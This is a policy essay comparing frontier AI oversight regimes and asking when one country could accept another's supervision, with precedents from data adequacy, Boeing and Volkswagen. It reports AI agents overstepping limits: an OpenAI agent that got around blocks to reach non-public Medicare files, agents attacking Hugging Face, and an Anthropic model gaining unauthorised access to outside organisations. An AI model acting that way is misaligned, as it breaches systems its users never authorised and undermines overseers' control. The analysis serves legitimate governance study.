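The lapse did little damage because Switzerland had prepared a ban on EU venues trading Swiss shares. With the ban in place, the EU rule no longer stopped European firms from trading those shares in Zurich, and the business moved there. An AI developer's home country could retaliate much more strongly. If Britain withdrew recognition from American oversight, the United States could restrict British access to American models, and the June export controls show that it has the means.

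Other withdrawals look technical. In July 2019, within weeks of the Swiss lapse, the Commission ended equivalence for credit-rating rules in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, because the EU had tightened its own rules and those countries had not matched them. The system is supposed to withdraw equivalence in such cases.

With personal data, politics has mostly favoured granting adequacy decisions. Brazil's decision was part of a broader free-trade partnership, as Duball notes in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, and the arrangement with Kenya is meant to complement an economic agreement. A trade motive doesn't make a finding wrong. The EDPB, which doesn't negotiate trade deals, highlighted how closely Brazilian law matches the GDPR, according to Kanstinger (2026) in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*.

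The decisions on the United States are more troubling. The Verfassungsblog article describes the immense political interest in keeping data moving across the Atlantic. The Commission has found the United States adequate three times, and the Court of Justice annulled the first two decisions. The Commission appears never to have repealed an adequacy decision on its own initiative. In January 2024, after reviewing the eleven decisions that predate the GDPR, it reported that all the countries and territories they covered were still adequate. That may well be true, but reviews that always reach the same conclusion are a weak safeguard.

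The charge is therefore partly right. Politics affects which countries the EU assesses, when it assesses them and how long the decision lasts, and in the Swiss case it ended a decision. The legal framework explains some of the difference between financial equivalence and data adequacy. The Commission treats financial equivalence as discretionary, so a country that meets every criterion still has no right to it. Data adequacy involves fundamental rights, and judges have overruled the Commission to protect them.

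For frontier AI, most of the pressure on a host government would probably be to grant recognition and keep it. Businesses want the newest models, and the largest home country is a powerful ally of many hosts. A host could put its criteria into law, have an expert body publish an assessment before ministers decide, and require ministers to give reasons if they depart from it. It should also list events that oblige the government to reconsider, since governments are more likely to wait too long than to act too soon.

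### Six findings an AI equivalence decision would need

The data and financial cases suggest six findings that a host should make before it accepts another country's oversight of frontier AI.

| Finding | What the host has to establish | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable duties | The home rules control the same risks and achieve the same result | "Essentially equivalent" protection under the GDPR |
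| Comparable scope and thresholds | The rules cover the developers, models and uses that could harm the host | Safe Harbour, which bound only companies that joined |
| Independent evaluation | Someone other than the developer tests its claims | Independent checks of clearing houses' margin models |
| A regulator with powers and independence | The authority can obtain evidence, order changes and resist pressure | The failed Ombudsperson, and the FTC after Slaughter |
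| Incident information that reaches the host | The authority learns of incidents and may pass them on in time | ESMA's cooperation arrangements |
| A record of enforcement | The authority has used its powers on real cases | The SEC's test for substituted compliance |

**Comparable duties.** The host should compare results separately for each risk, as the CFTC did for each category of rule. A foreign regime might be equivalent on securing model weights but not on testing whether models can help make biological weapons. A strict rule in one area can't make up for a weak one in another, because protecting a model from theft doesn't stop a customer from misusing it.

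**Comparable scope and thresholds.** Two laws can impose identical duties on different companies. If the home law applies only above a certain revenue, a small developer with a dangerous model escapes it. The law might also apply only from public release and miss models that the developer uses only internally. The host also has to check whose safety the home law protects. Section 702 failed the EU's adequacy test partly because it gave foreigners no guarantees, and an AI law could similarly count only harm to its own country's residents as a serious incident.

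**Independent evaluation.** Privacy law often lets companies certify themselves. The EU Court of Justice accepted this in principle in Schrems I, provided that effective supervision could detect and punish violations. Self-certification suits privacy better than AI. A company that misuses data usually leaves records or angry customers, but a dangerous ability in a model may leave no trace until somebody uses it, so an evaluator has to look for it. EU law requires clearing houses to have their margin models independently validated, because a flawed margin model can look fine until a crisis.

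**A regulator with powers and independence.** The host has to decide whom the regulator should be independent of. At a minimum, it should be independent of the developer, which requires rules on funding, staff and later employment. Independence from ministers is harder to secure. If a host insisted on European-style protection against dismissal, the reasoning in *Slaughter* would probably rule out any US federal agency with strong enforcement powers. A host could ask for something narrower, such as a law letting the agency publish an unfavourable finding and send it abroad without a minister's approval. That would protect the agency less, so the host should rely on it less.

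The host needs to learn about incidents, but a home regulator might be unable to share what it knows because of trade secrets or national security. The host therefore needs a written arrangement covering what the regulator will pass on, how quickly, and what it may withhold. Financial regulators also seek direct access to the firm's information. The SEC, for instance, wants assurance that foreign law won't prevent it from seeing a bank's records. A host could likewise require the developer to send it a copy of every incident report.

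New regulators have no record of enforcement, so a test that strictly required one would exclude almost every AI regime today. A host could instead grant recognition for a trial period and keep checking the results itself, as regulators did under the 1998 telecoms annex. The host should also be careful with enforcement statistics, because a regulator that has imposed no fines may be lax or may oversee developers who obey the rules. A case in which the regulator delayed or changed a release by a leading domestic developer would be much more persuasive.

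The host country can attach conditions to its decision to fill some gaps in the home country's oversight. If the home law doesn't cover small developers, the host can exclude them from the decision and assess them itself. If reports arrive too slowly, developers can send them directly to the host. Japan's extra rules for European data worked in this way. But a condition can't easily make a regulator independent or give it a history of enforcement. Where either is missing, the host can still use foreign test results as evidence, but it shouldn't hand over supervision.

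### Who would sue?

The Safe Harbour case reached the Court of Justice because Schrems complained. He was an identifiable person with a legal right to privacy, and he didn't have to prove that anyone had read his messages. It was enough that a company had sent, or could send, his data to the United States. Courts could also still give him a remedy, because the transfers were continuing and a regulator could stop them.

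Even so, the remedy was slow. Safe Harbour lasted more than 15 years and Privacy Shield lasted four. The first case also depended on Snowden's leak, because Schrems would have had little evidence without it.

Catastrophic AI risk lacks most of these advantages. Suppose the EU accepts American oversight, an American audit misses a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and the mistake puts everyone in Europe at slightly greater risk. No resident of Lyon can show that the mistake affects her more than her neighbours, and she may not know about it, because the test results are probably confidential. If someone uses the model to start an epidemic, many people will have a claim, but a court can't undo the harm by suspending the decision.

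EU law makes such a case especially difficult. A private person who asks the EU courts to annul an act addressed to someone else must normally show that the act concerns them directly and, in most cases, individually. Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers* points out that the General Court ruled on the substance of Latombe's case without deciding this question. Nobody can count on the judges doing so again.

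The affected companies would find it much easier to challenge a decision. If a host refused or withdrew recognition, a developer could show a clear financial loss and pay for good lawyers. Courts would therefore hear mainly from those who want more recognition, and governments would be sued more often for withholding it than for granting it carelessly.

A host can create a claimant by law, for example by giving an independent public body the right to see the confidential evidence, demand a review within a fixed time and take the government to court if it refused. Consumer or safety groups could have a right to start the process, as privacy groups do in Europe. The host could also make suspension automatic if the home regulator lost its legal powers or failed to report a serious incident on time, so that nobody would need to sue first.

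Suspension is only credible if developers have another way to comply. When the Court struck down Privacy Shield, it allowed no grace period, but many companies could continue with standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission. For AI, the obvious alternative is for the host to assess models directly. The host needs the staff, access to models and legal powers to do this before a crisis begins. Otherwise ministers would have to choose between cutting hospitals off from a model and continuing to trust a regulator that had failed. ESMA's advice on the London clearing houses suggests they would continue to trust the regulator.

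## Are the main frontier AI regimes close enough to count as equivalent?

The main frontier AI regimes place largely the same written duties on developers, so the first of the six tests, comparable duties, is the easiest to pass. The regimes differ far more in which models they cover, who checks a developer's claims and what the regulator can do about a bad result. As of December 2026, none of them passes all six tests.

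*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks up to June 2026. Six are bills from US states. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures recur: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (often with parts blacked out), assesses each model's risks, and takes steps to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for protecting models against theft.

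The agreement is weaker than it sounds. One of the nine is a California bill that the governor vetoed, and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are still at an early stage. CSIS describes the four measures as the minimum everyone involved could accept. The agreement also leaves out South Korea, Japan and China.

The table applies all six tests to eight regimes. New York's row describes a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

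| Regime | Duties | Scope | Independent evaluation | Regulator | Incident information for other countries | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding, the broadest | Models above 10²⁵ training operations, or designated | Expected, with exceptions | Strong powers | May share, no duty | Information requests |
| US federal | Voluntary tests; incident reports with no stated penalty | Tests cover cyber abilities | By agreement | Few powers over model safety | No duty | Export controls in June |
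| California | Binding | Models above 10²⁶; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Optional | Can sue for penalties | No duty | No known case |
| New York | Binding | As in California | Optional | Can seek penalties | No duty | Not yet in force |
| UK | None for frontier AI | Models that developers offer for testing | By agreement | AISI is not a regulator | No duty, some publication | None |
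| South Korea | Binding, general | Models above 10²⁶ | Not required | Small fines | No duty | Fines on hold |
| Japan | Voluntary | Broad | Voluntary | Guidance, no fines | No duty | None |
| China | Binding, mostly about content | Services open to the public | State review before launch | Strong powers | No duty | Active on content |

### Which models and which harms?

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted the same thresholds as California.

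CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 counted three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between that threshold and the EU's lower one. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the counts are probably too low. On these counts, a host with a rule like the EU's would stop covering most of the models if it accepted California's law instead.

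The revenue threshold leaves out small developers, however dangerous their models. An early version of California's law would have let the state's attorney general propose rules for these developers, but legislators dropped the idea.

The regimes also cover different harms. The American state laws centre on catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. In the EU, a single death, a serious cybersecurity breach or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure can each be a serious incident. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers for a week and nobody died, the EU would probably require a report, but California might not.

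According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), Gomez and colleagues compared California's incident rules with the EU's and found that the two systems already differ in their basic categories of harm. They also found no duty to report near misses and no way to count related incidents together when each falls below the threshold.

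The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which no American state law does. But the Code and the American laws all cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a host could still grant equivalence for those risks alone and keep its own rules on manipulation.

### Who checks the developer's claims?

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring developers to hire an outside evaluator, but both states dropped the requirement before their bills became law. California developers only have to disclose whether they used one. Illinois's recently approved bill, S.B. 315, does require outside evaluation.

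The EU's AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation either, but the Code of Practice does, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could exempt many of the models the rule is meant to cover. Anthropic might argue that Fable 5.2 was close enough to 5.1 to need no new outside test. And since qualified evaluators are scarce, a developer in a hurry could often say truthfully that it couldn't find one.

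Few other countries require model developers to evaluate their models, either themselves or through others. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, as of July 2026. They found no such binding duty outside the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample could test a model but had no power to act on the results.

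Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. Its AISI is probably one of the two most experienced government testers of frontier models, along with CAISI. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and that Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Developers choose whether to give AISI a model before release, tell it about incidents or act when it disagrees with their assessment. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access, require incident reports or stop a release.

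The most experienced testers therefore work under some of the weakest laws. The EU has the strongest law but, as far as is publicly known, has not completed an evaluation of a frontier model under its new powers. A host can't rely on the US, the UK or the EU alone for a complete system.

### What the US federal government can require

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring developers to show that such models were safe before release, but the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June created only a voluntary scheme.

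US officials finished the testing framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework tests models before public release to measure how well they can carry out cyberattacks, and that the government can invite developers to take part but cannot make them. CAISI also has separate testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover most of the leading American developers, so the government may see almost every important American model, but a developer that expected a bad result could decline.

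The October demand for incident reports carries no stated penalty, so a host would find it hard to call either measure a duty.

The June export controls on Fable give the US government something of an enforcement record, and few regulators have done anything so drastic. But the controls targeted foreign users, so a host should give them limited weight. They show that the government will act against Anthropic when it sees a threat to national security, but not that it would act on a risk that mainly affected people abroad.

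A bill before Congress would, if enacted, give the United States a much better chance of passing the tests on duties and on the regulator. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, but Democrats won both chambers in November and could reintroduce it.

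### Four months of EU enforcement

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks and restrict access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support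 model testing.

A second set of requests concerned incidents from the summer, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests also covered an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and that the Office had found Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient too. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

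A Commission spokesman warned developers on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a change to a model so far.

The Office has made a respectable start. It asked its first questions three weeks after it gained the power to do so, and it didn't accept two powerful companies' answers at face value. But a host that wants to rely on the EU needs to know what happens when a developer gives a bad answer, and nobody knows that yet. Legal experts also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If the Commission lost that argument, its powers would be much narrower than they look.

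The Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. Otherwise, a developer could even misstate whether its model was above the threshold.

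### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's law looks the most like California's. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, have a system for handling safety incidents and report to the science ministry. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a company like OpenAI, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation, which gives the law some force, but a host would want to see it use that power on a large developer before treating the law as equivalent.

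Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act contains no fines. Japan's AI safety institute publishes guidance on evaluation. A Japanese test could be good evidence, but Japan imposes no duty that another country could accept in place of one of its own.

China has strong powers over AI and uses them, though mainly for purposes other than frontier safety. Before a company opens a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it normally has to assess the service's security and register it with the internet regulator. The assessment concentrates on content, such as illegal or politically sensitive answers. National guidance also covers weapons and loss of control, but it doesn't bind developers. A model could pass the assessment and still be very useful to someone planning a cyberattack on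 a foreign power grid.

### Similar documents, different supervision

American and European rules are similar partly because the same people worked on both. CSIS gives the example of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who publicly supported the vetoed California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote a report that shaped California's law and was vice-chair of another EU group. The same few companies also commented on every draft. This overlap would likely produce similar wording even if the regulators later behaved quite differently.

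Developers can also use much of the same paperwork everywhere, but authorities differ in their ability to check it. Suppose Anthropic sends one safety framework to Brussels, Sacramento and London. The EU's AI Office can ask for access to the model and check whether the framework's claims are true. California can take Anthropic to court for breaking its published framework, but it has no team of evaluators to detect a breach. The UK's AISI has evaluators, but Anthropic can refuse to give them access. A host jurisdiction that compared only the documents would miss these differences and find all three regimes equivalent.

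Documents can also hide differences between companies. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Requiring every developer to assess catastrophic risks doesn't ensure that they all do it well, so someone has to review the assessments and send back the inadequate ones.

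Governments also miss deadlines in their own laws. EU member states were supposed to name a single contact point for AI supervision by 2 August 2025. According to Gao, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026. The delay matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, but it shows that a legal text may not describe what regulators actually do.

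Similar written rules are still useful. If two countries require the same safety framework and risk assessment, a host country can compare results directly. Similar rules also make a later agreement easier, because negotiators can focus on access and enforcement. They give the host a reason to examine the other country's supervision, but it should still carry out that examination.

### How Australia found out about the Medicare breach

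On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around blocks on an Australian government website. It reached public and non-public files in a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the data was aggregated, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal details were involved.

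EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, about the breach on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) adds that OpenAI had known since August, that the agent had also accessed three other systems, and that OpenAI sent the warning as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

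The incident is a hard case for the fifth test because none of the rules in the table would have required a report to the Australian government. California requires developers to report to the state, and the EU requires them to report to the AI Office. SB 53 lets California share reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but its list of recipients doesn't include foreign regulators. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach at home the day it was discovered, the Australian government might not have heard about it.

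A stricter deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Reporting deadlines usually run from when the developer learns of an incident, so under New York's 72-hour rule OpenAI would still have reported in August, not June. To learn sooner, a host would need developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice a breach when it happens. It would also need a staffed contact point so that the warning doesn't go to a general inbox.

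The World Internet Conference report found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Exchanging risk information across borders was another clear weakness.

Publication can help where the law doesn't. In July 2026, AISI and two developers described cases in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs. Any government could read these accounts, but Britain has no duty to produce them and could stop.

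### Would Australia accept foreign evaluations?

Australia responded by planning its own regime. On 10 November, the government announced a regulator for frontier AI and six duties for developers, who would have to keep security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and follow updated standards. The duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

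The government has yet to write most of the details. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 but has not published the size of the penalties. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting, within set deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and attacks by AI agents. It also recommended finding ways to encourage reports of near misses, for example by limiting how the authorities may use what a developer discloses, and that officials explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

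Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese didn't directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed rules. That question deserves an answer before the bill reaches parliament. The breach was the reason for the new regime, but it did little damage, so a definition of "incident" that required serious harm would not cover it.

Published accounts of Australia's plan don't say whether an evaluation done abroad would count. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) says companies must "allow independent evaluation of their AI models", and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, calls this third-party evaluation. Neither description requires the evaluator to be Australian. The new regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute, which might run tests itself, review foreign ones,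 or both.

A parliamentary committee wanted more intrusive oversight. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also proposed that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Most developers train their models elsewhere, so this condition would give Australia little leverage over them. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would support mandatory incident reporting.

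Australia hasn't drafted its law yet, so it could still let the regulator accept foreign evaluations that meet published criteria. For example, the evaluator must have had full access to the model, tested the exact version sold in Australia and done no recent work for the developer. The regulator could then focus on whatever the foreign evaluator had missed. Australia should be much less flexible about incident reports. The Medicare case suggests that developers should report incidents directly to Australia, whatever they have already told their home governments.

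### Which regimes could pass now?

Equivalence can hold in only one direction, because a strict home regime may meet a lenient host's requirements without the reverse being true. The next table omits the last test, enforcement, because no regime yet has a convincing record of enforcing frontier safety rules. Any equivalence decision made now should therefore be provisional.

| Home regime | Host | Duties that could pass | What would fail |
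|---|---|---|---|
| EU | California or New York | Safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation and security | The most urgent incident reports |
| New York, from January | California | The same, plus incident deadlines | Little on paper |
| California | New York | Safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation | Most incident reports, which come too late |
| EU | South Korea | Risk assessment and mitigation | Reports to the Korean ministry |
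| California | EU | Safety framework, for the largest developers and shared risks only | Smaller models, wider risks and outside evaluation |
| US federal | Any | None, but test results are useful evidence | Binding duties |
| China | EU or a US state | None | Duties on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

The EU is the strongest candidate for a home regime because it covers more models and more risks than any American state. A developer that follows the Code of Practice would meet most of California's requirements, but not those for incident reports. The Code allows between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm, while both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California would need a new law to accept compliance with the Code, because its existing clause covers only federal rules.

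Unfortunately, the pairs of regimes best suited to recognition are the ones where it would matter least. Hardly any frontier developer has its headquarters in the EU, so few companies could use EU oversight as their home oversight. An American developer that already follows the Code could still benefit if California accepted the Code in place of its own rules, but California would then be relying on a foreign regulator to supervise a local company.

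Most hosts want to know whether they can rely on American oversight of American developers through an equivalence decision. For now they can't, because the federal measures are mostly voluntary and no state law except Illinois's requires independent evaluation. A host could accept California's rules on safety frameworks for the largest developers, use CAISI's cyber tests as evidence, and require developers to report incidents to it directly. That would save some paperwork, but the host would still have to judge for itself whether a model is safe enough.

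Britain and Japan face another obstacle as hosts because they have no binding frontier AI duties of their own to compare foreign rules with. The first gap the British committee identified is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. Ministers would have to decide how much help with a cyberattack is too much before they could say whether American or European rules prevent it. Until then, Britain can still use foreign test results, but it can't sensibly declare a foreign regime equivalent.

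Chinese oversight could not count as equivalent for the risks that American and European rules both cover, and this problem is growing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that Chinese developers increasingly release models with open weights, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A host country will have to test these models itself or rely on a third country that has done so. It needs no one's permission to test them, because anyone can download the weights.

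## Can a government be trusted to audit its own leading companies?

A home regulator may have all the powers it needs and still have reasons not to use them. When Anthropic sells Fable around the world, the United States gets most of the profits, taxes and skilled jobs, and its armed forces benefit from having a leading developer at home, but the people harmed by a bad release could live anywhere. Foreign regulators therefore have good reason to doubt a government's audits of a national champion, a company whose success that government treats as a national interest.

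### Gains at home, harm abroad

A simple calculation shows how far apart two honest governments could be. Suppose that releasing a model brings the world a benefit *B*, and that with probability *p* it causes a disaster costing *H*. A country that receives a share *b* of the benefit and bears a share *h* of the harm comes out ahead if *bB* is greater than *phH*. It should therefore accept any risk up to

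*p* = (*b* / *h*) × (*B* / *H*).

Let the disaster cost 1,000 times as much as the benefit. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Who decides | Share of benefit | Share of harm | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government that counts everyone equally | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| The home country | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| A host country | 2% | 5% | 0.04% |

The home regulator, acting in good faith, could approve the model at about twelve times the risk the host would tolerate.

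The gap depends on the hazard. An engineered epidemic would kill people in the home country too, which raises *h* and lowers the risk that country should accept. A cyberattack on Australian hospitals would do very little harm to the United States, so a purely self-interested American regulator would make little effort to look for that risk. Real governments are less coldly calculating, and they care about allies and their reputation. But the formula suggests that a host should trust the home regulator more on risks that also threaten the home country.

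### Why the home regulator may still be the best one available

A host government usually encounters a model late, when the developer may already have trained it and used it internally for months. A theft or loss of control could happen in that time. Only the home government can send inspectors into the building, compel engineers to hand over test logs and stop a training run. The European Commission can back its demands with fines and market restrictions, but its officials cannot search a data centre in Texas.

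The home government may also know things it will not share. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Few other governments could have helped, because few have people who know which answers are dangerous. A host government that insisted on running its own test for this risk might end up with a worse test.

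A catastrophe could also harm officials in the home country and their families, and a careless approval could ruin the industry they want to promote. If an American audit missed a disaster, foreign buyers would have less reason to trust the next American model.

Aviation offers evidence for this view. Other countries relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify Boeing's aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that US airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years. But two crashes of new Boeing aircraft within five months prompted the review.

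### Boeing and the FAA

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX model on 8 March 2017. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both accidents, a sensor gave false readings and new flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. A Boeing organisation of 1,500 people did most of the certification work.

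The FAA did not get important information from those employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a June 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

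In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

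FlightGlobal reports that an FAA analysis of 3 December 2018, after the first crash, predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots of a recovery procedure, and it considered this sufficient until Boeing could fix the software. It did not ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

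The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A foreign inspector who checked only whether the FAA obeyed its own procedures might therefore have given it a good report. The joint review, which the FAA commissioned from its own staff and experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities, warned that complying with every rule doesn't necessarily make a complex system safe. The review also said, as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, that delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved.

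The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had gradually reduced its own work on American aircraft under a 2011 agreement with the United States. But before it let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, it insisted on certifying Boeing's changes itself. AINonline (2019) reported that it also demanded a review of safety-critical systems that the agreement had left to the FAA. About 20 EASA experts worked on the case for about 20 months.

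The change continued after the MAX grounding ended. AINonline's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, promised more independent reviews of American designs, and also of Canadian and Brazilian ones, although neither Canada nor Brazil had been the first to certify the MAX. Ky warned that the extra scrutiny would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly.

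Congress tightened the law in December 2020. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that the new requirements significantly prolonged the approval of the smallest MAX, which came only in August 2026. The FAA certified the largest, the MAX 10, in October. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) report in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canadian and European regulators were still validating it in December and that Canada had run its own flight tests near Seattle. Transport Canada expects to finish in early 2027. These regulators still start from the FAA's certification, but more than seven years after the second crash, they continue to check the parts that worry them most.

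### Volkswagen and Germany's motor authority

Once one EU member state approves a type of car, it can be sold in all of them. Germany's motor authority, the KBA, approved many of Volkswagen's diesels. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using a defeat device, software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

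Volkswagen had put software that cheated emissions tests in about 11 million cars worldwide, most of them in Europe. The American case concerned only about 590,000 vehicles, according to European Sources Online. Yet the United States exposed the fraud, after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and California's regulator pressed Volkswagen to explain the results.

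European authorities had known for more than a decade that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Yet the European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that none of them suspected or searched for defeat devices (L24), and that most member states ran no additional tests to explain the gap. Some authorities lacked staff and expertise. Carmakers hired the technical services that tested their cars, and some tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories.

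The inquiry also found that member states had imposed no penalties on carmakers, withdrawn no approvals and ordered no recalls. The finding on recalls seems unfair to Germany, since the KBA ordered Volkswagen to recall about 2.4 million cars in October 2015. German prosecutors later fined the company €1 billion. Both actions came after an American agency had exposed the cheating.

Germany had a direct interest in Volkswagen because the state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the company's voting rights and the state's premier sits on its supervisory board. In December 2016 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany and six other countries over their handling of emissions cheating. It also accused Germany and Britain of refusing to share technical information from their own investigations.

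The KBA was tougher on a foreign company. It tested Fiat's cars and reported that the emission controls in one model switched off after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than a standard test. Italy, which had approved the car, defended Fiat. The campaign group Transport & Environment, in *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*, complains of Fiat's "special treatment" and blames national regulators for 29 million highly polluting diesels on Europe's roads.

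The EU replaced its car approval rules in 2018, after the Parliament called for a new regulation and stronger EU oversight (European Commission, 2017). Since September 2020, member states have had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. A country can also act against a dangerous or non-compliant car without waiting for the authority that approved it. A car approved in one country can still be sold throughout the EU, so manufacturers kept most of the benefit of recognition.

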